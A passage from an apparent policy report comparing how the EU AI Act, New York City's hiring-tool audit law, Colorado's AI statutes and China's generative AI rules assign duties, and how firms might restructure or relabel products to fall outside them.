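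Firms would then have a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies do this. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Companies couldn't avoid it by relabelling, but they would get no credit for moving computing power to safety research. Westover and Sheffield instead propose allowing exceptions and counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. A company could try to make its work appear to fit an exception, and they suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and product development if auditors find them too hard to judge.

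## The EU's high-risk systems: provider, deployer and stated purpose

The EU decides whether a hiring tool is a high-risk system by its intended purpose, not its training compute. The provider states that purpose itself, so a vendor can affect its own duties by rewording a manual or a sales brochure. The European Commission set limits to this in its draft guidelines of May 2026. The Act's deadline for the guidelines was 2 February, but in September *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI providers by the law firm Slaughter and May, still referred to a draft. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, expects national authorities to follow the guidelines even though they are not binding.

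### From stated purpose to legal class

The classification rule, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, makes a system high-risk in either of two cases. The system may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or, like the hiring vendor's tool, it may have a purpose that appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing.

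The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as its instructions, sales material and technical documentation describe it. The provider must classify the system before first selling it. According to the European Commission, the classification doesn't depend on whether any customer later uses the system for the listed purpose. Under the Act, if a customer uses the system for something the provider has consistently ruled out, that alone does not make the provider's product high-risk, even if the provider could have foreseen the misuse.

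Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the vendor, as provider of a high-risk tool, must manage risks throughout the tool's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. The vendor must also examine its data for errors and bias, test the tool before sale, write technical documentation and assess whether the tool conforms with the Act. After sale, it must keep monitoring the tool. The employer, as deployer, must have competent people oversee the tool and tell candidates that it is in use, in addition to the duties already described. It can do most of this with documents from the vendor. If the employer becomes the provider, it has to produce those documents itself, perhaps for a model whose workings it has never seen.

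### The exception for narrow and preparatory tasks

A provider can keep a tool out of the high-risk class even when the tool has a listed purpose. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision's outcome. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission interprets narrowly.

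| Condition | Task that may qualify | Task that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing where officials departed from earlier practice | Proposing a new assessment based on those patterns |
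| Preparatory task | Supplying the relevant legal provisions and guidelines | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The vendor could probably exempt a program that converts CVs into a standard format or finds duplicates, but not one that predicts who would do the job well. Profiling recruiters also counts. In the Commission's example, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exception if it also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics.

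Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons before selling the system, register it in an EU database and give authorities the written assessment on request. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. The fine for misclassification targets deliberate circumvention, so the penalty F in the first section's inequality depends heavily on motive. A provider whose assessment was plausible but wrong may only have to start complying. A careful written argument is therefore an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of a fine, both for honest firms and for firms trying to avoid the rules.

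The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the four conditions and the profiling rule unchanged. It reduced the information that providers must enter in the database, though it still calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. The shorter entries may make it harder for outsiders to judge a claimed exemption, since the provider's full reasoning goes only to authorities that ask for it.

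McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note for employers, reports that many organisations have looked to the exception as a possible way to avoid high-risk status, but concludes that it offers them limited relief. The note doesn't identify any organisation that redesigned a product to fit the exception.

### Little evidence before December 2027

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These dates were postponed from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The postponed rules include Article 6, on classification, and Article 25, on when someone else becomes the provider. So no vendor has yet had to register an exempted tool, and no employer has become a provider by changing one.

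The lack of documented avoidance is therefore very weak evidence of how firms will behave once the rules apply. Some may already be designing products with 2027 in mind, but the guidelines could still change, and a vendor that drops a feature now might have dropped it anyway. The database will provide the first systematic evidence, because it will show which providers claim the exception.

The transition rules also let firms lawfully avoid the high-risk duties. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant rules apply can keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that sold its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 could sell the same tool to a thousand more in 2028. A significant design change would end this protection, and systems intended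 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Vendors whose tools rely on a language model probably gain less from freezing a design than vendors of simpler systems, because language models improve quickly and replacing the model might count as a significant change. A rush of launches in autumn 2027, followed by unusually few updates, would suggest that vendors were using the transition rule to avoid the duties, but would not prove it, because firms also hurry products out for commercial reasons.

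### Three events that create a new provider

Under *Article 25* of the EU's AI Act, a distributor, a deployer or anyone else takes on the provider's duties in three situations.

In the simplest situation, an employer becomes the provider by putting its own name on the vendor's high-risk tool, although the two can agree by contract to allocate the obligations differently. Article 25 mentions such agreements only for branding, so a contract is unlikely to shift the duties in the other two situations.

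An employer also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk tool and the tool remains high-risk. A change is substantial only if the original provider neither foresaw nor planned it in the conformity assessment, and it either affects the tool's compliance or alters its purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion. The retailer also feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are likely to amount to a substantial modification.

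Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Lowering the cut-off involves no new code or data, yet it could affect more candidates than the video feature. How a change is classified depends largely on what the vendor's original assessment covered. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs the vendor more but lets customers make many changes without a new one, while a narrow assessment leaves the next one to whichever customer changes something.

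The third event is a change of purpose. A firm becomes the provider if it takes a system that was not classed as high-risk and gives it a purpose that makes it high-risk, even if the firm doesn't change the software.

In all three situations, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

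Risk can also increase without any of the three events. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and one vendor recalibrates a tool that scores patients' surgical risk. The update makes the scores more accurate, but two of the other systems rely on them and may now work less well. The update may not count as a substantial modification of any of the four systems, and nobody was trying to avoid the law.

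### A general assistant that an employer uses to rank applicants

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for office work, and its terms of service forbid customers to use it for hiring. An employer connects the assistant to its applicant database anyway, writes standing instructions for comparing CVs with a job description, and has the assistant return a ranked list.

Schnurr considers almost the same case, without the ban, and concludes that the employer becomes the provider, even though it trained nothing, because it gave the assistant a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) similarly argues that the user of a multi-purpose system determines its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. That argument goes too far as a general rule, because the Act defines purpose by what the provider intends and publishes. The maker's own marketing may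 therefore have made the assistant high-risk before any employer used it.

Banning the use of the assistant for hiring therefore protects the maker only if the rest of its material is consistent with the ban. The European Commission wants any limit on use to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. If the maker's website offers CV ranking as an example, the ban doesn't protect the maker, which was already the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then normally be only the deployer, because the rule on changed purpose covers only systems that were not classed as high-risk. But because the maker never classed its assistant as high-risk, an authority could read the rule literally and treat the employer as a provider too.

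| What the maker tells customers | What the employer does | Likely provider of the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| All its material excludes hiring | Builds a ranking tool on the assistant | The employer |
| The terms exclude hiring, but the sales material shows CV ranking | The same | The maker, and possibly the employer |
| The assistant suits any task, with no exclusions | The same | The maker, and possibly the employer |
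| All its material excludes hiring | Lets HR staff use the assistant to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear |

Where the ban works, the maker isn't the provider of the hiring system and doesn't have to help the employer comply. The employer then has all of a provider's duties but may have no right to the documentation it needs to meet them. It could stop using the assistant for hiring, which is presumably what the law intends. If it continues, candidates are assessed with a tool that the employer, as its provider, cannot fully explain or test.

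The employer might have another claim to the maker's help under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. As Schnurr notes, this paragraph makes no exception for suppliers that have banned high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether the maker could still have to cooperate. The text does not rule out a customer acquiring that right by breaking its contract, though that would be a strange result.

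Lawyers also doubt how far a provider can rely on its terms alone. Slaughter and May raises the question for foreign providers whose output reaches the EU. The Commission has said that unauthorised use further down the chain should not by itself bring such a provider under the Act, but the firm asks what the provider must show beyond its terms. It expects strict terms, repeated notices to users and, where available, technical limits. In hiring, a maker could train its assistant to refuse to rank applicants, which would be good evidence that its ban on such use is sincere. But the Act doesn't specify whether a ban must be backed by technical limits, and a maker with many business customers may have little idea what they use the assistant for.

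The hardest case in the table is an employer that never decides to use AI for hiring, but whose HR staff start by summarising CVs with the assistant and later ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If small changes in use count as a change of purpose, many ordinary employers would become providers because of how their staff use a general tool, but if only large changes count, an employer could let the assistant shape its hiring without officially adopting it. AI agents make the problem harder because an assistant with access to a company's systems might begin sorting applications as part of a broader task that nobody had connected with recruitment.

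### Testing the ways out

Providers are free to narrow a system's purpose. The European Commission accepts, for example, that a tool which assesses only companies' creditworthiness is outside the rule on scoring individuals, even if it assesses an owner who is backing a company loan. Narrowing works best when the product really does less, though that is hardly avoidance. If the wording changes but the product and its promotion stay the same, the exclusion is unlikely to hold. Neither the Commission nor Schnurr gives a real example of a firm that narrowed a purpose only on paper.

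A company selling an AI assistant to schools cannot escape the high-risk duties by calling it general-purpose. It would do better to exclude grading and admissions everywhere it describes the assistant's purpose, and let customers decide how else to use it. A school that then used the assistant to grade exams could itself become the provider. Schnurr describes a less obvious case in which university staff use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the papers by hand. The assistant never assesses a student, but an error in a sample solution could affect everyone's mark.

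A firm that prompts a model instead of fine-tuning it avoids the compute test for modified models, but this does not change whether its system is high-risk. Prompting might help a firm that adapts a tool already classed as high-risk, since new instructions look less like a substantial modification than retraining does. But Schnurr includes prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Firms commonly build products through prompting, as the IT company with the GPT-4 chatbots did, but prompting also costs less than fine-tuning, so its use is poor evidence that a firm is trying to avoid legal duties.

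Having a recruiter approve each ranking does not help the vendor escape the high-risk duties either, because the EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Colorado and New York City have their own tests of how much a tool influences the outcome.

In a subtler version, the recruiter would quickly rank the candidates first, and the vendor would then present its tool as improving finished human work. The European Commission rejects this too if the tool produces a materially different result or changes anyone's rights or economic position. A tool that moves a candidate from the rejected pile to the shortlist does both.

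Adding a rule-based layer does not take most products that use a language model outside the Commission's definition of AI. Slaughter and May note that the definition excludes basic data processing and simple prediction, but that it almost certainly covers a system using a large language model. In the tag-and-sort design from the first section, the model still affects the ranking.

Slaughter and May still see a gap, because the Commission has not explained where one system ends when AI is connected to ordinary software. The hiring vendor gains little from that uncertainty, since its tagging component evaluates candidates by itself. A firm with an older statistical scoring tool has a better argument that it falls outside the Act, because it is sometimes unclear whether such methods count as AI. A vendor that replaced its model with fixed rules would leave the Act's scope, but it would have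 a different product.

Several uses on the list apply only to public authorities, so an authority might try to escape the high-risk duties by outsourcing the task. William Fry, another law firm, thinks this would not work. The Act also covers systems intended for use on an authority's behalf, including by private companies carrying out delegated work.

A vendor that ranks real applicants and calls it a pilot would have trouble relying on the research exemption, which requires a purely scientific purpose, or the exemption for pre-release testing, which excludes tests in real-world conditions. The Act does let providers test high-risk systems on real people, but it requires a plan, registration, official oversight and informed consent.

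Schnurr sees a weakness in these safeguards applying only to high-risk systems, because a vendor that has classed its tool as merely preparatory also escapes the testing rules until an authority objects. Companies already test unreleased models on public comparison websites, on random users of existing products and with selected business customers. Schnurr finds it unclear where such testing ends and market release begins. Firms have good reasons to test this way, including finding faults before a wider release, so the practice is not in itself a sign of avoidance.

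### Proposed remedies

Schnurr recommends that the AI Office publish criteria for substantial modification, with examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance already does for medical software. This would make it harder for a firm to defend an incorrect classification as an honest mistake. However, firms could design their updates to match the examples that do not qualify.

Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. This would catch a firm that split one large change into ten small ones, which testing each update separately could miss. Schnurr acknowledges the extra compliance burden, which would also fall on firms that update often for ordinary reasons. The check would be simplest when one firm made all the updates. If a vendor made six and its customer made four, someone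 would still have to decide which of them became the new provider.

Schnurr also argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules, because firms might otherwise delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper series, and large software companies would benefit from this reading. The argument is still reasonable, because a vendor that delays fixing a biased tool harms the candidates the Act is meant to protect.

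Schnurr also wants guidance on when everyday use by staff turns a general assistant into a high-risk system, and on what duties a maker still has to its customers if it has banned such use. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines on Article 25, an employer in the worked case cannot be sure whether it is a provider or what help it can demand.

With some exceptions, the 2026 amendment stops a laboratory from changing its supervisor by moving its hiring product into a subsidiary. The AI Office previously had exclusive power to supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. As the European Parliament and Council explain, this power now also applies when separate providers within the same undertaking develop the two.

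Another possible remedy is to link the AI Act to product liability, so that a firm that avoids the provider's duties may still have to pay for the harm it causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It can also make a company that substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer. If courts interpreted "substantial" the same way under both laws, a company could not easily claim to be the maker under one and only a user under the other. But the link would also make being the provider more expensive, which would give firms another reason to pass that role to someone else.

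Liability under the directive would do little for a job candidate whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so the candidate would usually have to rely on discrimination or data-protection law.

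## Hiring software in Colorado and New York City: duties on the business that uses the system

An employer in New York City that uses software to rank job applicants may have to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies only to employers and employment agencies, not to the company that built the software, and only when the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with duties for both developers and deployers, but replaced it before it took effect. The new version applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

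### When a score counts as substantial assistance

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. Under a rule issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, the output substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a recruiter.

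Suppose the employer in the hiring chain weights the vendor's score at 40% and an interview and a work test at 30% each. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the others. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%, the law no longer applies, even though the software and the applicants are the same. The employer could also ask the vendor to split the score into "skills" and "fit", worth 30% each, and give the interview 40%. The software would then supply 60% of the total, but neither score would outweigh the interview. The rule does not specify whether to add the two scores together.

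Giving the software's score less weight helps only if somebody considers every applicant. If 1,000 people apply and recruiters open only the 100 highest-ranked CVs, the software alone has rejected the other 900. In the rule's example, an employer that uses a tool to screen CVs needs an audit even though people make the final hiring decision.

The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. An employer that uses software to search online profiles and choose whom to invite is not screening candidates under this definition, so the people it passes over get no notice. Recruiters also have many reasons to search this way that are unrelated to the rule.

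The department revised its first draft in December 2022, after comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. It said it wanted the definition to have "greater focus". Many speakers at a hearing in January 2023 addressed the narrowed definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). The final rule widened the range of techniques that count as AI but did not change the weighting test.

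### Why an employer might prefer not to be covered

An employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test. Unlike a provider claiming the EU's exception, it does not have to register an exempt tool or file its reasons.

If New York City's law applies, an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. In the city's sample figures, the tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

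The law sets no minimum ratio, but US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer that publishes a poor audit therefore gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance*, a study of employers' behaviour, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. So S in the inequality from the first section includes the legal risk of publishing as well as the auditor's bill.

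### The study of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) measured which audits and notices a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked at the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

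| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided, correctly or not, that their tool falls outside the definition. Some may never have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have kept their audit private. Employers that published no notice may instead send it by email or post after somebody applies.

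An outsider sees the same empty web page in all these cases. The study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers.

Only 26 employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Their replies don't show how they reached that conclusion, since an employer with no hiring software would give the same answer as one that had reweighted a score to escape the audit. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023) had found published results from just five companies that September.

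Some employers appear to have misread the test or hoped that applicants would misread it. They told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law still applies if a tool's output outweighs every other criterion. One employer published an audit but argued, in a long disclaimer before it, that the law did not cover its tool.

### Employers that stopped using the tools or withheld audits

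One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had also turned away from the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. These firms changed their hiring because of a legal duty, but this is better described as withdrawal than avoidance. An employer that really stops using the software is not disguising anything, and its applicants no longer face the risk that the audit was meant to reveal.

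More troublingly, several auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the result. An employer that kept using the tool without posting the audit would be breaking the law, so this would be evasion.

The published figures fit that account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that level. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios for two demographic groups before the students began searching. It may have stopped using the tool in the city, and it did not reply when the researchers asked. Selective publication is the most likely explanation for the pattern, but the data cannot prove it.

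### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

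Enforcement also depended on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Even if an applicant suspected an undisclosed tool and knew enough about the law to complain, the complaint would probably not have got through.

The 17 problems concern companies that had published something, so they are little help in estimating how many employers wrongly exempted themselves and published nothing. Such an employer was very unlikely to be fined in those two years. It had little reason to restructure, because it could save the audit fee by publishing nothing.

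The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This would help because an inspector cannot learn from a website how much weight recruiters give to a score. Since the audit, the department has gained more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). If more inspections follow, employers will have a stronger reason to reweight their scores, because staying silent will be riskier.

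### Colorado's first law, which never took effect

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, applied to AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, loan or home. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision and it could alter the outcome. An employer could not have avoided the law by cutting a score's weight from 40% to 30%, because a score worth 30% can still change who gets the job.

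Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to give deployers documentation about the system. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact at least once a year, notify people and offer an appeal against an unfavourable decision.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on any impact assessment the developer had supplied. A small employer would have relied on the vendor's assessment instead of producing its own. The exemption also gave it a reason not to retrain the tool on its past hiring decisions, even if retraining would have made the tool better suited to its vacancies.

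The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge continued. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the first law had been "pretty aggressive". No deployer ever had to comply with the first law, so nobody can know whether firms would have kept their staff below 50 or limited what their tools did to escape it.

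### Duties under the replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps separate duties for developers and deployers but removes most of the preventive ones. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the bill drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Existing discrimination law still applies.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (from 2027) |
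|---|---|---|
| Influence on the decision | Assists in it and is capable of altering the outcome | Is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Developer | Reasonable care against discrimination; documentation | Documentation; notice of important updates; records |
| Deployer | Reasonable care; risk programme; impact assessments; notices; appeal | Notice; explanation after an unfavourable decision; correction of data; human review; records |
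| Small deployers | Could rely partly on the developer | No exemption |

The employer must tell applicants about the tool before using it, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and to tell the applicant how to find out which tool it used and who made it. The applicant can ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, but the employer only has to provide one "to the extent commercially reasonable".

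The vendor is a developer, and so is the tuner, because it makes a component intended for a hiring tool. The laboratory probably is not, as long as it doesn't design or market its general model for hiring decisions. Developer status under Colorado law depends on what each company intended and advertised, so nobody has to calculate a share of training compute. A developer can lose that status if an unaffiliated party changes the intended use of its system. Because the party must be unaffiliated, a vendor can't have a sister company make the change to shed the status.

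Under Colorado's law, an employer that sets up a general AI office assistant to rank applicants would be a deployer. It would not normally also be a developer, because the law excludes companies that build or adapt a tool for internal use. Under the EU's rules, the same employer could take on all of a provider's duties. It has fewer duties in Colorado, but the assistant's maker doesn't have to send it any documentation unless the maker sold, licensed, marketed or configured the assistant for decisions like hiring. The applicant may then get an explanation with little technical detail, since the employer has to pass on such detail only to the extent that it receives it.

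### How much influence is enough

The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" gives employers a new argument. If a recruiter decided to reject an applicant before the software gave a low score, the employer could say that the score did not affect the decision. Under the first law, it would have been enough that the score could have changed the recruiter's mind. But this argument has limited practical use, because the employer has to give notice before using the tool, when it cannot yet know which decisions the score will change. The statute also lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways of affecting an outcome.

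| How the employer uses the software | New York City | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the lowest-ranked half unread | Applies | Applies |
| Score 40%, interview 30%, work test 30% | Applies | Applies |
| Score 30%, interview 40%, work test 30% | Does not apply | Applies if the score affects the outcome |
| Summarises CVs without scoring or ranking them | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |

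Vendors are most likely to test Colorado's law on the case in the last row. The law excludes tools used "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A vendor could describe a list of CVs sorted by best match as "organised", although an applicant at the bottom would call it ranked. The statute has two exclusions for this kind of work, and only one requires that the system produce no ranking or inference that materially influences the decision. Colorado's attorney general may settle the point with rules that include examples and presumptions.

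Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, has promoted much narrower state bills, which apply only when AI is the "controlling factor" in a decision. A score worth 40% of a decision meets New York City's test if no other factor weighs more, but its vendor could argue that the score does not control the decision when people supply the other 60%. Neither Colorado law adopted the "controlling factor" wording.

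All these tests become less reliable when recruiters defer to the software. Yew and colleagues warn that adding a human reviewer may not reduce the harm, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. A recruiter who officially gives a score 30% of the weight may also let it influence how they read the interview notes. New York City's rule is the most vulnerable to this because it depends on which criterion weighs most, and an employer can record weights that nobody follows.

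### Contracts, lawsuits and the vendor's own liability

A vendor that accepts its legal role might still use a contract to shift the cost to its customers. Colorado's new law partly blocks this. In a discrimination case, a court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a clause that makes one pay for the other's discriminatory conduct is void. Both may still buy insurance. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of the new rules.

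The vendor is liable in such a case only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, configured it for or agreed to. Vendors therefore benefit from describing their products' uses narrowly, as they do under the EU Act, and an employer that goes beyond those uses bears the risk alone.

Outside Colorado, the main test of a vendor's liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting or advancing candidates to its software. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally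 let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

The agency theory makes it harder for a vendor to avoid liability by arguing that a statute names only employers. The vendor's natural defence is that its customers make the decisions and the software only helps them. An employer trying to stay outside Local Law 144 would make the same argument. But if recruiters never see the people the software screens out, the software is making those decisions, so the employer needs an audit and the vendor may be liable as its agent.

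### Whether the employer is the right party to regulate

It makes sense to put duties on the employer because it knows how much the score counts and whom it rejected, and it is already in contact with the applicant. A developer may never see applicants' names, in which case it cannot notify them. A city can also regulate employers within its borders much more easily than software companies based elsewhere.

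Auditing suits the employer less well, because even the auditor it hires usually cannot see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings, as *Null Compliance* points out. New York City eases this problem by letting employers that use the same tool share an audit based on their combined data, provided they contribute any records of their own. Colorado's documentation duty goes further by requiring the vendor to describe the training data and the tool's known limitations to every deployer.

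New York City's results are therefore weak evidence against deployer duties in general. The city let employers decide privately whether the duty applied to them, penalized those that published unfavorable audit results, and relied on an agency that missed most of the problems in what it reviewed. A law that put the same audit duty on vendors, but let each vendor decide privately whether its product "substantially" assisted anyone, could lead to the same lack of disclosure.

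Colorado's law fixes some of these weaknesses but keeps others. Companies will find it harder to escape by changing the weight given to the system's output, and a rejected applicant should get an explanation without having to search a website. But deployers still judge for themselves whether the law applies, and only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company that unknowingly breaks the law for the first time will usually get 60 days to fix the violation before facing a case, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. A company that wrongly decides it is exempt therefore risks little the first time. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of one employee's time for the first year.

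From January 2028 the attorney general must report how many cases the state has brought and how many cure periods it has offered. Those figures will not include employers that wrongly treated themselves as exempt and were not caught.

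## China: duties on services offered to the public

China's main rules on generative AI impose duties on a company once it offers generated content to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can train a language model of any size and run it for its own staff without owing any of these duties. The rules are set out in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies.

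### Who counts as serving the public

Article 2 of the Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to supply text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. The hiring vendor would probably fall outside the Measures because only the employer's recruiters, not the public, see its rankings, even though the rankings affect candidates.

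汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that the April 2023 draft had no such exclusion and applied to anyone developing or using generative AI products to serve the public. The final version dropped the reference to development and added the exclusion. In *平衡与发展*, three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), attribute the change to public comments. They expected it to spare laboratories considerable compliance work during model development and to reassure companies that wanted AI tools for their own staff. A company that keeps its model in-house is therefore relying on an exclusion that regulators created deliberately.

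The Measures do not define "the public". On scope, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of official answers to journalists, only repeats Article 2. A free chatbot clearly serves the public, unlike a tool on one company's internal network. An app for the 50,000 members of a trade association is harder to classify, as is a "business" account that anybody can open by typing in a company name. An authority could reasonably treat the business account as a public service, since nothing limits who signs up.

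Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who supplies a generative AI service, including through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model. A laboratory can therefore be a provider even if users only see another company's app. The company running the app is also a provider, so both may owe duties for the same answer. The definition probably doesn't cover a laboratory whose customers all use the model internally, because the Measures define a generative AI service as one offered to the public.

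### Content, data and security

The content duties are the most distinctive. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion of the state, endangers national security, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, is pornographic, or is false and harmful. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a content producer, so it gains little by arguing that the user asked for the text. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report it to the authorities. It must also act against anyone who uses the service to break the law.

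The data duties cover training as well as use. In training, a provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. If people label its training data, it must give them clear rules and check samples of their work. Once the service is running, the provider may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep records that identify users.

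The provider must also keep the service secure and stable, handle complaints, and take steps to stop minors from becoming dependent on it. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works. A company that builds a model for internal use and opens it to the public two years later may therefore have to account for data it collected before the Measures applied to it.

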